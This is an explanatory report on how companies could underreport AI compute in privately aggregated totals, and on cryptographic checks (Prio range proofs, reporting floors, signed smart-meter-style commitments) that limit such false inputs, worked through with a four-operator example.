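# Underreporting and False Inputs in Private Totals of AI Compute

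## How a private total of AI compute is formed, and where a false figure enters

AI compute is the amount of arithmetic that chips perform to train and run AI models. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for fractions. Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties learn the sum of their private numbers and nothing else about them. With these methods, operators, the companies that run AI chips, could publish the total compute they used in a quarter while each kept its own figure private.

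Cryptography can guarantee that the operators' figures are added correctly, but not that the figures are true. If an operator enters a figure that is too low, the total will be too low as well, and the secrecy that protects honest operators also prevents anyone from seeing which entry was wrong.

### Who wants a total, and why an operator might report low

Much of the interest comes from people preparing for agreements that do not exist yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calls verification infrastructure for AI data centres vital preparation for potential international agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one use for a total, called compute accounting. A verifier adds up the declared and verified use of chips, compares it with the most the chips could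 have done, and checks whether the difference is large enough for a forbidden training run. A private total could supply the figure for chip use without revealing any individual company's figures.

Companies have a reason to keep their compute totals private. *Emission Impossible* (2025), a proposal for carbon reporting by data centres, treats a centre's total energy use as commercially sensitive because it reflects the operator's business volume and profitability. A compute total would give competitors much the same information more directly.

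*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, warns that under compute rules developers may understate the compute behind a model to escape the duties that come with a high figure, or may fail to declare a large training run at all. The incentive to underreport changes a little when the total is shared. If crossing a ceiling brings inspections or cuts for everyone, the largest operator probably has the most to lose, and its entry can also change the total the most.

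Current laws that impose duties based on compute mostly apply to one model at a time. Erben and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model could pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for classifying a model that generates text or images as general-purpose. In the United States, Data Center Validated End Users (facilities with standing permission to receive controlled chips) must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026).

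Nobody appears to run a private total of AI compute yet, though secure aggregation is already used for other data. Su, Bangalore and colleagues, in *SCIF*, list Apple, Google and Mozilla among the organisations that have deployed Prio, a well-known system of this kind. The nearest published proposal for data centres, *Emission Impossible*, concerns emissions. An operator would prove to each customer what that customer's usage emitted, without disclosing the centre's total or anyone else's share. Even ordinary checking of compute is immature. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list the verification of compute workloads as unsolved. Avellar and Grunewald rate audits of the capacity that cloud companies provide to customers as "novel", meaning that export-control authorities do not currently use them.

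### The four cryptographic tools

Additive secret sharing splits a number into random-looking shares that add up to it. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) starts from a version in which each participant splits its number into one share for each aggregation server and sends them out. Each server adds up the shares it receives and publishes the result, and these results add up to the total. All the arithmetic is done modulo a prime number p, so it wraps round to zero on reaching p, like the hours on a clock. Someone who holds all but one of a figure's shares learns nothing about the figure, however much computing power they have, so the figures stay private as long as at least one server does not pool its shares with the rest. The prime must be larger than any total that honest figures could produce, or the total may wrap round and be wrong.

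A commitment fixes a figure without revealing it. The operator combines the figure with a long random string, runs the two through a one-way function such as a cryptographic hash, and publishes the result. Observers cannot work out the figure from the result, and the operator cannot later substitute a different figure. The commitment does not show that the figure is true, so an operator can commit to a false one. Cankaya and colleagues propose using commitments for a whole data centre. Taps on the wires between the cluster and the outside world would hash everything that passes, and an auditor could later demand the data behind a given hash to check compliance.

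The holder of a private key can compute a digital signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly that message. If a meter signs its readings, the operator cannot change one afterwards without invalidating its signature. A valid signature does not prove that the reading was correct when the meter signed it, or that the operator has no copy of the key.

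A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a hidden value satisfies a stated rule and reveals nothing more. When the rule concerns a reported figure, such as "this number lies between 0 and 500", the proof is a validity proof. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh require that the servers checking their proofs accept a valid value from an honest participant, reject an invalid one with overwhelming probability however the participant cheats, and learn nothing about the value except that it is valid. The rule can refer only to numbers that the checker already holds in some form, such as shares, commitments or signed readings, so the proof cannot check those numbers against the chips themselves.

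### Four operators and a threshold

An operator's figure is itself the product of four others:

compute = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that it used over the period. Erben and colleagues give this formula for a single training run and call it the hardware-based approach. The European Commission (2025) includes a hardware-based approach in the annex to its guidelines on training compute. Applying the formula to all of an operator's chips over a quarter gives the operator's entry.

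Suppose operator A runs 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ninety days are 7.776 million seconds, so A's compute is about 3.11 × 10^26 FLOP, or 311 units of 10^24 FLOP. The EU's threshold for a single model is 10 of these units. A's inputs are ordinary by the figures in Erben and colleagues' study. An Nvidia H100 peaks near 10^15 FLOP per second in the common 16-bit format, xAI's Memphis cluster reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024, and language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of peak.

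Operators B, C and D have 200, 150 and 100 units. The true total is 761. A hypothetical agreement requires a review whenever the total exceeds 600.

A now claims 10% utilisation instead of 40% and enters 78. Here is what happens to that entry with three aggregation servers and the small prime 1009 (a real system would use a far larger one):

| Operator | Figure entered | Share to server 1 | Share to server 2 | Share to server 3 |
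|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 412 | 655 | 20 |
| B | 200 | 903 | 118 | 188 |
| C | 150 | 37 | 764 | 358 |
| D | 100 | 586 | 291 | 232 |
| Sum, modulo 1009 | 528 | 929 | 819 | 798 |

A's three shares add up to 1087, or 78 after subtracting 1009. The servers' sums add up to 2546, and subtracting 1009 twice gives the published total of 528. Every step is carried out correctly, and no review takes place. With the same two random draws, an honest entry of 311 would have changed only A's third share, from 20 to 253. Server 3 cannot tell which of these shares comes from the honest entry, because every number from 0 to 1008 is equally likely to be a share.

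A regulator who could see A's own report would have reason to question it, because 10% utilisation is well below the usual range for training, but the total doesn't show that figure. A could instead make smaller cuts to two inputs, which compound because the formula multiplies them. Reporting 30% utilisation over 55 days gives 143 units and a total of 593, and neither input would look odd even if the regulator could see it.

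### Why the protocol is still secure

None of this counts as an attack in the standard theory. Secure multiparty computation is the study of how parties who distrust one another can compute something from their private inputs, and secure aggregation is one of its simplest cases. *Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Goldreich, 1998) defines security by comparison with an ideal model, in which the parties give their inputs to someone they all trust, who computes the result and returns it. A real protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve nothing against it that they couldn't also achieve in the ideal model.

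Suppose the four operators whisper their figures to an incorruptible accountant, who announces the sum. If A whispers 78, she announces 528, and a protocol that does no worse than the accountant will announce 528 as well. The result is still private, because nobody learns more than the sum and what follows from it, and still correct, because 528 is the sum of the four entries. Goldreich notes at the outset that each party may change its input before entering the protocol, and that this is unavoidable even with a trusted party. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh make the same allowance in their definition of robustness, under which malicious participants may affect the output only by misreporting their private values. In their example, a system can stop a car from reporting 100,000 km/h but not from misreporting its actual speed.

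The definition does limit A in one useful way, because in Goldreich's model with an honest majority, dishonest parties must choose their replacement inputs without knowing the honest ones. A needed to remove more than 161 units to bring the total under 600, and it had to guess that number. Its cut of 233 was enough because the others came to 450. If they had come to 550, the total would have been 628, still above 600. This protection is weak, though, because A may know its competitors' size fairly well from public sources, and colluding operators may pool their true figures before they decide what to enter.

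Goldreich also notes in a footnote that if the other parties can verify an input, a secure protocol can prevent its owner from replacing it. The owner can then only join with the correct input or stay out. For compute, the practical difficulty is making the input verifiable without making it public. Even then, an operator that is free to stay out can leave its compute out of the total.

### Five kinds of false input

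A figure can become false at several points between the chip and the share, and a check that catches a false figure at one point may miss it at another. The table shows five ways this can happen with operator A's figure while B, C and D report honestly.

| Kind of false input | What A does | A's entry | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed number | Enters a value that stands for minus 200 | 809 | 250 |
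| Altered reading | Meters show 40% utilisation; A enters 10% | 78 | 528 |
| Faulty measurement | Meters themselves show 10%; A passes it on | 78 | 528 |
| Omitted hardware or jobs | Reports 25,000 of its 100,000 chips | 78 | 528 |
| Wrong counting rule | Leaves out operations that the rule counts | 207 | 657 |

A malformed number is one that no honest report could contain. It is the most damaging kind of false figure because it lets A cancel other operators' compute as well as hide its own. In arithmetic modulo the prime 1009, adding 809 is the same as subtracting 200, so A's entry of 809 brings the total to 250, less than B, C and D together reported. It is also the kind that cryptography handles best, since a range proof can show that a hidden entry lies between 0 and some maximum.

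An altered reading is a correct measurement that the operator changes before entering it, as in the running example. Signed readings are the natural remedy, and comparing two self-reported numbers is a weaker one. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator compare the hardware-based figure for a training run with a second estimate, six times the number of active model parameters times the number of training tokens (the chunks of text the model learns from). They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, and they note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A fourfold cut like A's would fall between those two figures. They also concede that the comparison cannot detect fraudulent reporting as such, because the developer supplies the inputs to both estimates.

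A measurement can be wrong even if the operator does not alter it. The instrument may be poorly calibrated, limited by its software or deliberately tampered with, and a signature on its output will still be valid. As an example of a software limit, Erben and colleagues report that current tools cannot measure a graphics chip's utilisation separately for several processes that share it. If one process trains in a 16-bit format while another serves users in an 8-bit format, which typically has twice the peak rate, it is unclear which peak rate to use in the formula. They recommend using the rate for the smaller format, which may overstate the total.

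Omission leaves every reading true but the set of readings incomplete. A can leave out three quarters of its chips and reach the same 78 as before, with authentic signatures on everything it reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers hidden rooms in data centres and whole undeclared clusters, and warns that spreading training over many small sites makes inspections harder. A can also leave out jobs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a developer that claims to use 80% of its data centre for inference (running finished models) while the entire facility trains a new model. If the total counts only training, A would enter 62 on that claim. Checks against omission need a list of what should be reported, and perhaps spot audits to test whether the list is complete.

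An operator can apply a wrong counting rule in good faith, even when its meters are accurate and its list of chips is complete. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If A's chips recompute at that rate and A counts only the operations the model needed, its figure falls from 311 to 207. The total of 657 still triggers the review, but two operators counting this way could change the outcome of a closer case.

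Sources also disagree about what counts as training compute. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would exclude it because such data does not itself update the model and can easily be reused in other training runs, though they acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act suggests including it. They also ask whether a model made by combining ten models of 10^25 FLOP each should count as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. They would count only the compute of the largest component, but admit that a developer could exploit this to hide FLOP.

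Counting every operation the chips executed would avoid most of these disputes, because the hardware formula includes operations regardless of their purpose. It therefore cannot separate training from inference, and the EU's thresholds apply only to training compute.

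## Prio: proving that a hidden number lies in an allowed range

A range proof can stop operator A's entry of 809, which stood for minus 200. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh designed Prio around this kind of check. They intended it for statistics collected from millions of phones, cars and web browsers, which one participant could otherwise ruin, but the method works the same way for four operators.

A participant sends each server a share of its number and a share of a proof that the number is valid. The servers exchange a few short messages and then accept or reject the number. The rule for validity can be anything that a fixed series of additions and multiplications modulo the prime can test. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh call such a series an arithmetic circuit, and they use the name Valid for the circuit that tests the rule.

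### A ten-digit rule for the four operators

Suppose the agreement allows entries from 0 to 1023 units, the numbers that ten binary digits can express. Operator A sends shares of its entry x and also shares of ten more numbers, β₀ to β₉, which it claims are the binary digits of x. Valid then tests two things:

x = β₀ + 2β₁ + 4β₂ + … + 512β₉ (the sum of 2ⁱ·βᵢ)

βᵢ(βᵢ − 1) = 0 for each of the ten digits

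A product modulo a prime is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so the second condition holds only if every digit is 0 or 1. The largest number that ten binary digits can represent is 1023, so by the first condition x is at most 1023.

The example needs a larger prime than before. Ten binary digits can express every number modulo 1009, including 809, so the rule would exclude nothing. For b-digit entries, Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh require a modulus of at least 2^b times the number of participants. Here that is 4 × 1024 = 4096, and the next prime is 4099. Four valid entries can total at most 4092, so their sum cannot wrap round. Minus 200 now becomes 3899 instead of 809.

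| Entry x | Digits A claims, β₉ to β₀ | Do they add up to x? | Is every βᵢ(βᵢ − 1) zero? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 311 | 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| 78 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| 3899 (minus 200) | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | No, they make 1023 | Yes | Rejected |
| 3899 (minus 200) | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 3899 | Yes | No, β₀ gives 3309 | Rejected |
| 3000 | 5 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 | Yes | No, β₉ gives 20 | Rejected |

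If A enters a negative or huge number, it must break one of the conditions, though it can choose which. The true figure of 311 and the false figure of 78 both pass.

### How the servers test digits they cannot see

Checking the first condition takes the servers almost no work. Each server can add its shares of hidden numbers, or multiply them by known constants such as 512, and the results are correct shares of the answer. Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder, because if each server multiplies its own shares, the results don't add up to the product. The second condition needs one such multiplication for each of the ten digits, so A does these multiplications itself and proves to the servers that it did them correctly.

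A numbers the multiplications from 1 to 10 and constructs two polynomials, f and g. For each multiplication t, f(t) is the left-hand factor and g(t) is the right-hand factor, so f(1) = β₀ and g(1) = β₀ − 1, up to f(10) = β₉ and g(10) = β₉ − 1. A picks f(0) and g(0) at random. Each polynomial has degree at most 10, so these eleven values determine it. The product h = f·g has degree at most 20, and h(t) is the result of multiplication t. If A is honest, h(t) is zero for every t from 1 to 10.

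A sends each server a share of f(0), of g(0) and of the 21 coefficients of h. It doesn't need to send f and g themselves, because each server can work out its own shares of them from these values and the shares of the digits it already holds. This works because finding a polynomial through given points takes only additions and multiplications by known constants. In longer circuits, one multiplication may feed into another, and the servers then compute their shares of the intermediate results from their shares of h.

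The remaining check is whether f·g equals h. If A lied about any result, they differ. At the first false result, the factors are still correct, so f·g equals the true product at that point and h does not.

To test for equality, one server picks a random number r, and the servers check whether r·(f(r)·g(r) − h(r)) is zero. This needs a single multiplication of hidden numbers, however many the rule contained. For it the servers use a method by the cryptographer Donald Beaver. A supplies shares of three further numbers, a, b and c, where a and b are random and c = a·b. The servers publish the differences d = f(r) − a and e = r·g(r) − b, which reveal nothing because a and b are random. Then

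r·f(r)·g(r) = d·e + d·b + e·a + c

Since d and e are public, each server can compute its share of the right-hand side alone.

In most earlier protocols the servers had to create such triples themselves, which took a lot of work. Taking the triple from A avoids that work but gives A another way to cheat, since it could send a c that differs from a·b. The error shifts the test value by a constant, which A has to choose before it knows r. The test includes the extra factor r because of this possible error. If f·g and h differed by 20 everywhere, A could pass a test without that factor at every r by sending a triple with an error of minus 20. With the factor, the test value is 20r plus the error, which is zero at only one r.

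A successful test shows that the servers hold shares of the true results. They must still check that those results satisfy the rule. In Prio's basic form, Valid has one output, which must equal 1. For a rule made of several conditions, Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh have each condition output zero when it holds. The servers multiply each output by a random number, add up the products and publish their shares of the sum. If any condition failed, the sum is almost certainly not zero.

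The random values f(0) and g(0) protect A against a dishonest server. Without them, a server could add 1 to its share of a digit, run the check as usual and see whether the entry still passed. A digit of 0 would become 1 and pass, while a digit of 1 would become 2 and fail, so the server would learn the digit.

### The chance of cheating, and who must be honest

A rule with one digit shows how the odds arise. Suppose A claims a digit of 5, so the factors are 5 and 4 and the true result is 20. With random values f(0) = 7 and g(0) = 3, the polynomials are f(t) = 7 − 2t and g(t) = 3 + t, and their product is 21 + t − 2t². If A sent that product, the servers would see that the digit was invalid, because the product is 20 at t = 1. A instead sends h(t) = 21 + t − 22t², which is zero at t = 1. If the servers pick r = 10, then f(r)·g(r) is −169 and h(r) is −2169. The difference is 2000, and multiplying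 it by r gives a test value of 20,000, which is 3604 modulo 4099. Because this is not zero, the servers reject the entry.

A could have chosen an h that agreed with f·g at two points, but no more, because the difference between them has degree 2. The extra factor adds a third value of r at which the test gives zero. In general, a non-zero polynomial of degree n has at most n zeros modulo a prime. If the rule has M multiplications, the tested polynomial has degree at most 2M + 1, so a cheat passes the test for at most 2M + 1 values of r. The chance that a cheat passes is therefore at most (2M + 1)/|F|, where |F| is the size of the number system, here the prime.

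For the ten-digit rule the bound is 21/4099, or about 0.5%, and the random weights in the final step add at most another 1 in 4099. A real system would use a far larger modulus. With one near 2^128, as Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest, the bound falls to about 6 × 10^−38. More computing power would not help A, because the bound comes only from counting values of r and does not assume that any problem is hard to solve.

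The check relies on A not knowing r in advance. If a dishonest server told A the value, A could choose an incorrect h that agreed with f·g at that point. Prio therefore keeps malformed entries out only if every server is honest, though it keeps entries private as long as at least one is. A dishonest server can also make the others reject a valid entry.

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh considered protecting the check against faulty servers but decided that it might not be worth the loss of privacy. If the system must still produce a correct total when k of its s servers fail, the remaining s − k servers must be able to compute it on their own. They could then also recover a single operator's entry. Privacy would hold only against groups of at most s − k − 1 servers. With three servers and one allowed failure, any two could expose A's figure.

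### What counts as a correct total

Prio's robustness means that dishonest participants can affect the total only by misreporting their values. The formal definition relies on a set of allowed values. It requires that, if all the servers follow the protocol, the published result is, except with negligible probability, one that could have come from the honest entries combined with some allowed value for each of the others.

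In the running example, the honest operators contribute 450 units and the allowed values run from 0 to 1023, so any total between 450 and 1473 satisfies the definition, including both the true total of 761 and the false total of 528. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh acknowledge that "Prio cannot prevent a malicious client from submitting an untruthful data value."

### Setting a floor

Since the definition permits any allowed value, an agreement could narrow the set of allowed values. With a public floor L, an operator can understate its true figure by at most that figure minus L.

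Suppose the agreement assumes that chips run at 20% utilisation or more. For A's 100,000 chips over 90 days, that is 155.5 units, so A must enter at least 156 and can hide at most 155 of its 311. The total is then at least 606, which triggers the review. A floor of 19% would allow an entry of 148 and a total of 598, which would not. Even with the 20% floor, if all four operators really ran at 40%, they could agree to report 20% and halve the total.

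Enforcing a floor of 156 takes little extra work. A supplies ten more binary digits, for x − 156, and the servers run the same check on them alongside the first check. The false entry of 78 gives −78, which is 4021 modulo the prime and too large to write in ten binary digits.

It is less clear who should choose L. A regulator could start from published utilisation figures, such as the 20% to 60% typical of language-model training runs, but a whole fleet over a quarter also includes chips that are under repair, waiting for work or serving users. Operators would have reason to argue for a low floor, and the honest ones might have good evidence for it. A separate floor for each operator would fit better, but it would have to reflect the size of the operator's fleet. Anyone who saw the figure of 156 and knew the assumed utilisation could then work out roughly how much hardware A had, which is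 much of what the private total is meant to hide.

Prio has a variant, meant for uses such as spam filters, in which the servers keep the rule secret from the participants. A regulator could use it to keep a minimum confidential, so that A would not know the lowest entry that would pass. A would still learn something each quarter from whether its entry passed. Unlike ordinary Prio, the variant protects entries only against servers that follow the protocol.

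Suppose A's chips were idle for most of the quarter, perhaps because a power connection came late, and their true utilisation was 10%. Then 78 is the correct figure, but the servers reject it as they would a false one. If A enters 156 to get through, the total rises from a true 528 to 606 and triggers an unnecessary review. The sensible remedy is an exemption, in which A shows an inspector its figure and some evidence that the chips were idle. A loses some privacy, and a dishonest operator would apply for the same exemption, so the inspector still has to judge the evidence. The floor still helps, because an inspector can now examine a low figure that would otherwise have stayed hidden in the total.

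How the servers handle a rejected entry matters as much as the floor. Prio's servers discard it and add up the rest, which is reasonable when only a few entries among millions are bad. With four operators, discarding A's entry leaves a total of 450, lower than A's lie would have made it. An agreement would therefore have to treat a rejection as a reason to inspect, and withhold the total until the matter was settled. Prio allows for this because its servers can keep a list of registered participants' keys and wait until enough participants have submitted valid entries. For compute, the servers would have to wait for every operator, so any operator could hold up the total by sending an invalid entry.

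### Consistency between chips, hours and FLOP

Making A report the inputs to its figure would also tighten the rule. A would send shares of its chip count, active hours, utilisation and total, and Valid would check that the total equals the product of the other three and the peak rate. Prio already has rules of this type. When Prio computes a variance, for example, each participant submits a number and its square, and the servers check that the second is the square of the first.

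A can satisfy such a rule with an entry of 78 in at least three ways:

| Chips | Days active | Utilisation | Total, in units of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90 | 10% | 78 |
| 25,000 | 90 | 40% | 78 |
| 100,000 | 22.5 | 40% | 78 |

Since all the numbers come from A, the rule may catch a careless error but places no limit on a deliberate lie.

The rule becomes useful once someone else knows one of the numbers. If an authority has delivery records for 100,000 chips, the second row fails. A can still shorten the active time or lower the utilisation, so the agreement needs limits on those too. If the active time is also known to be 90 days, A can only lower the utilisation, and the 20% floor sets the minimum at 156. Without a reliable chip count, the 20% floor is nearly useless, because A could report 25,000 chips, which lowers the minimum to 39, and its 78 would pass.

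The authority could keep its count private by sending the servers shares of it. The servers could then subtract it from A's count and check that the result was zero. The hard part is getting a count that A did not supply and that covers chips A would rather leave out.

### What the proofs cost

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh tested Prio in 2017 on five servers in five data centres in the United States and Europe. Prio ran 5.7 times slower than a system that collected the same data with no privacy, while a system that used earlier zero-knowledge proofs ran 267 times slower. Prio was faster than the second system mainly because it avoids public-key cryptography, which needs much heavier arithmetic than the additions and multiplications in Prio's proofs. A participant submitting 100 small integers needed about 0.03 seconds on a workstation of the time.

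Four operators reporting once a quarter could use even the slower proofs. Speed would matter if every chip or every job submitted its own entry. *Private Analytics via Streaming, Sketching, and Silently Verifiable Proofs* (Rathee, Zhang and colleagues) describes a system called Whisper that lets servers check a large batch of proofs by exchanging one 128-bit number, provided all the proofs are valid. If some fail, the servers search the batch for them. In one test, 100,000 participants, as many as A has chips, each submitted about a thousand numbers, and 1% of them cheated. Each server sent 0.2 megabytes, compared with 415 for Prio3, a successor to Prio, but each participant had to send about a tenth more data.

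### Later designs

Several later systems check long lists of numbers because they are built to train a shared model on data that stays on many people's devices. Each device sends an update of perhaps a million numbers, and a single oversized update could ruin the model. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) lets one server enforce limits on such updates, so it doesn't need several organisations that will not collude. A participant with a standard laptop can prove in under 80 seconds that each of 250,000 numbers stays within a 16-bit limit, and the proofs add only about a tenth to the data sent. One version of ACORN stops when it detects cheating, while the other identifies the cheats and removes their entries. The first is probably safer for compute totals, since removing A's entry would leave its chips out of the total.

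*PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) limits the Euclidean length of a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squares. Here too, a huge sum can wrap round and look small modulo a prime. PINE detects this by adding and subtracting randomly chosen entries of the list, which tends to give a large result if the sum of squares has wrapped and a small one if it hasn't. For a list of a million numbers, the proof adds about 0.5% to the data sent, compared with more than 1,500% for earlier exact methods.

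These limits suit model training better than compute reporting because they stop participants from sending numbers that are too large, whereas an operator wants to send one that is too small. A limit on length also applies regardless of sign, so minus 200 would satisfy a limit of 1023. An agreement would still need a range rule like Prio's to exclude negative numbers. Even in model training, Bell and colleagues cite tests in which size limits blocked many attacks, but persistent attacks aimed at rare inputs still worked.

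SCIF, by Su and colleagues, can check entries even when some servers are dishonest, which Prio cannot. It rejects malformed entries as long as fewer than a third of the servers are malicious, so tolerating one bad server requires at least four servers in total. It also guarantees that the servers deliver a total and that no bad server can exclude an honest operator's entry. These guarantees would matter in a compute agreement, where a rejected entry might lead to an inspection and a rival might gain from causing one. In a test with 500 participants who each sent 10,000 numbers, the work took under 10 seconds for each participant and under 40 seconds for the servers. However, SCIF provides weaker privacy than Prio, which protects entries against all but one of its servers.

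In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), the participants check one another's proofs under the supervision of a single server. Operators could in principle do the same without outside checkers, but a group of only four could tolerate few dishonest ones. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) also uses a single server and removes cheats from the total, but with much less communication. It needs three rounds of messages however many participants there are, whereas Ma and colleagues put the cheat-removing version of ACORN at 9 to 13 rounds for a thousand participants. *Armadillo* assumes that its server follows the protocol, though the server may try to learn individual entries.

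### Deployment and standards

Prio's method is already in use, though for data about people and devices. Most real systems use two servers, as Rathee and colleagues explain. The second server needs an operator that will not collude with the first server's operator. ISRG, a non-profit, has filled that role for Mozilla and the US National Institutes of Health, and offers the service to any organisation through its Divvi Up project. A compute agreement could presumably find a neutral operator in the same way, although the parties to an international agreement might not accept an American operator such as ISRG.

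Standardisation is well advanced but unfinished. Barnes, Cook and colleagues (2026) are drafting a specification that includes Prio3, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions*, in the cryptography group of the Internet Research Task Force. This is the research counterpart of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. The draft went from version 18 in January 2026 to version 22 in August. Its intended status is "Informational", so it would document the method without becoming a formal internet standard. A separate IETF group on privacy-preserving measurement is developing the Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP), through which participants and servers would exchange the data. *In-Band Task Provisioning for DAP* (Wang and Patton, 2026) adds a way to set up new measurements within that protocol.

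None of these systems checks whether a figure is true. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues write that the public rule "defines a syntax for the inputs", and Barnes and colleagues promise only that servers can detect an invalid measurement. Ma and colleagues accept that dishonest participants can still misreport within the legitimate range, and Rathee and colleagues accept the same for private data. A's 78 satisfies the ten-digit rule, so all of these systems would accept it. A proof could expose it only by comparing it with numbers that A did not choose, such as signed meter readings.

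## Smart electricity meters: proving that a hidden total matches signed readings

Electricity suppliers face much the same problem with their customers as a regulator would face with operator A. A smart meter records a household's consumption every 15 or 30 minutes, which lets the supplier charge different prices at different times of day. The readings also show when people get up, eat and go out. If customers kept the readings private and calculated their own bills, some would pay too little.

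*Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering* (Rial and Danezis, 2010) and *Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing* (Jawurek, Johns and Kerschbaum, 2010) describe a solution in which the meter signs its readings in a hidden form, and the customer calculates the bill and proves to the supplier that it follows from the signed readings. Operator A could prove its compute figure in the same way if its meters signed what they measured. It could then no longer enter a utilisation of 10% into the total when its meters had measured 40%.

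### How a customer proves a bill

In the version by Jawurek and colleagues, the meter makes a commitment to each of the day's readings. It signs the list of commitments together with the number of the first time interval, and sends the readings, commitments and signature to a small device in the customer's home. The device fetches the current prices and works out the bill. It then sends the supplier the bill and the signed commitments, without the readings, plus one extra number that lets the supplier check the bill against the commitments.

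The supplier doesn't have to trust this device, because a wrong bill would fail the check, so it could be an ordinary router or a program on a PC. Only the meter needs secure hardware, and its secure part only has to make commitments and sign them. The meter could calculate the bill itself, but it would then have to receive and verify price lists, and Jawurek and colleagues expect this would make it considerably more expensive.

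Rial and Danezis divide the work in a similar way but allow more complicated prices. For example, a customer might pay 2 per unit for the first 3 units, 5 for the next 4 and 8 for the rest, so that 9 units cost 42. The supplier must not learn which rates applied, since that would reveal roughly how much the customer used. So for every reading, the customer proves in zero knowledge that the price comes from the supplier's signed price list. When the rate depends only on the time of day, the supplier already knows it, and a faster version of the protocol works without zero-knowledge proofs.

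The faster version is enough for a compute total, which adds up readings without any hidden rates. On one core of a server of the time, with 2048-bit numbers, Rial and Danezis verified about 11 readings per second with the general version and 28,000 with the fast one. If each of A's 100,000 chips produced a reading every half hour for 90 days, there would be 432 million readings. The same core would need about four hours to verify them with the fast version and more than a year with the general one.

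### Adding numbers inside commitments

The proof needs commitments that can be added while the numbers in them stay hidden, which the hash-based commitments described earlier don't allow. Jawurek and colleagues use a type named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen. For a reading x_i, the meter picks a random number r_i and computes

C_i = g^(x_i) · h^(r_i)

Here g and h are fixed public numbers, and all multiplication is modulo a large prime. Multiplying two powers of the same number adds their exponents, so

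C₁ · C₂ · C₃ = g^(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) · h^(r₁ + r₂ + r₃)

The product of the commitments is therefore a commitment to the sum of the readings. The supplier can compute this product from the signed commitments. The customer then reveals the two sums in the exponents, and the supplier checks that they give the same product.

Suppose A's meter signs three monthly readings of 120, 100 and 91 units, which add up to 311. The example below uses the prime 2039, with g = 4 and h = 9. The powers of 4 and 9 repeat after 1019 steps, so exponents add modulo 1019. A real system needs far larger numbers. Microsoft's *Privacy-friendly smart metering* (2016), a guide for meter manufacturers, uses commitments of 256 bytes, or about 600 decimal digits, for 4-byte readings.

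| | Reading x | Random number r | Commitment 4^x · 9^r, modulo 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 120 | 417 | 1061 |
| Month 2 | 100 | 88 | 521 |
| Month 3 | 91 | 902 | 1623 |
| Combined | 311 (sum) | 388 (sum, modulo 1019) | 1524 (product) |

A checker multiplies the three signed commitments and gets 1524. If A claims 311 and gives 388 as the random number, the checker computes 4^311 · 9^388, which is also 1524, and accepts. If A claims 78 with the same random number, the result is 1643, and the checker rejects the claim.

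A could keep the 78 and look for a different random number. With such a small prime it would succeed, because trying all 1019 possibilities finds 523, and 4^78 · 9^523 is 1524. Every possible figure has a random number that fits it, which is also why 1524 gives no information about 311. With numbers of realistic size, finding the random number that fits 78 means solving the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody knows how to do in practice. The proof is weaker in this respect than Prio's, whose bound on cheating holds however much computing power A has.

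A could also calculate 523 directly if it knew how g and h were related. The relation here is that 4 equals 9^556 modulo 2039, and anyone who knows this can open a commitment as any figure they like. So someone other than A must choose g and h, and in Rial and Danezis's protocol the supplier does.

Raising the commitment C_i to the power of the price t_i multiplies the hidden reading by t_i, so the supplier can turn commitments to consumption into a commitment to the bill. A compute agreement could weight number formats in the same way. The meters would sign each chip's busy seconds in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, adjusted for utilisation, and the checker would weight them by the public peak rate for each format.

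### Readings left out

The proof shows that A's figure is the sum of the commitments it submitted, but A may not have submitted all of them. If A drops the first two, the third still carries a genuine signature and A can open it with 91 and 902, so the proof is valid. With 450 units from the other operators, the total becomes 541, and no review takes place. Dropping only one reading would not avoid a review, because the total would be at least 641.

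Rial and Danezis warn that customers can pay less by reporting fewer readings if the supplier doesn't know how many to expect. Their meter therefore numbers its readings and signs each number along with the commitments. The supplier keeps its own count and rejects a bill that skips a number, so A could not submit the third reading alone. A could still submit only the first, making its entry 120 and the total 570, because omitting the last readings leaves no gap in the sequence.

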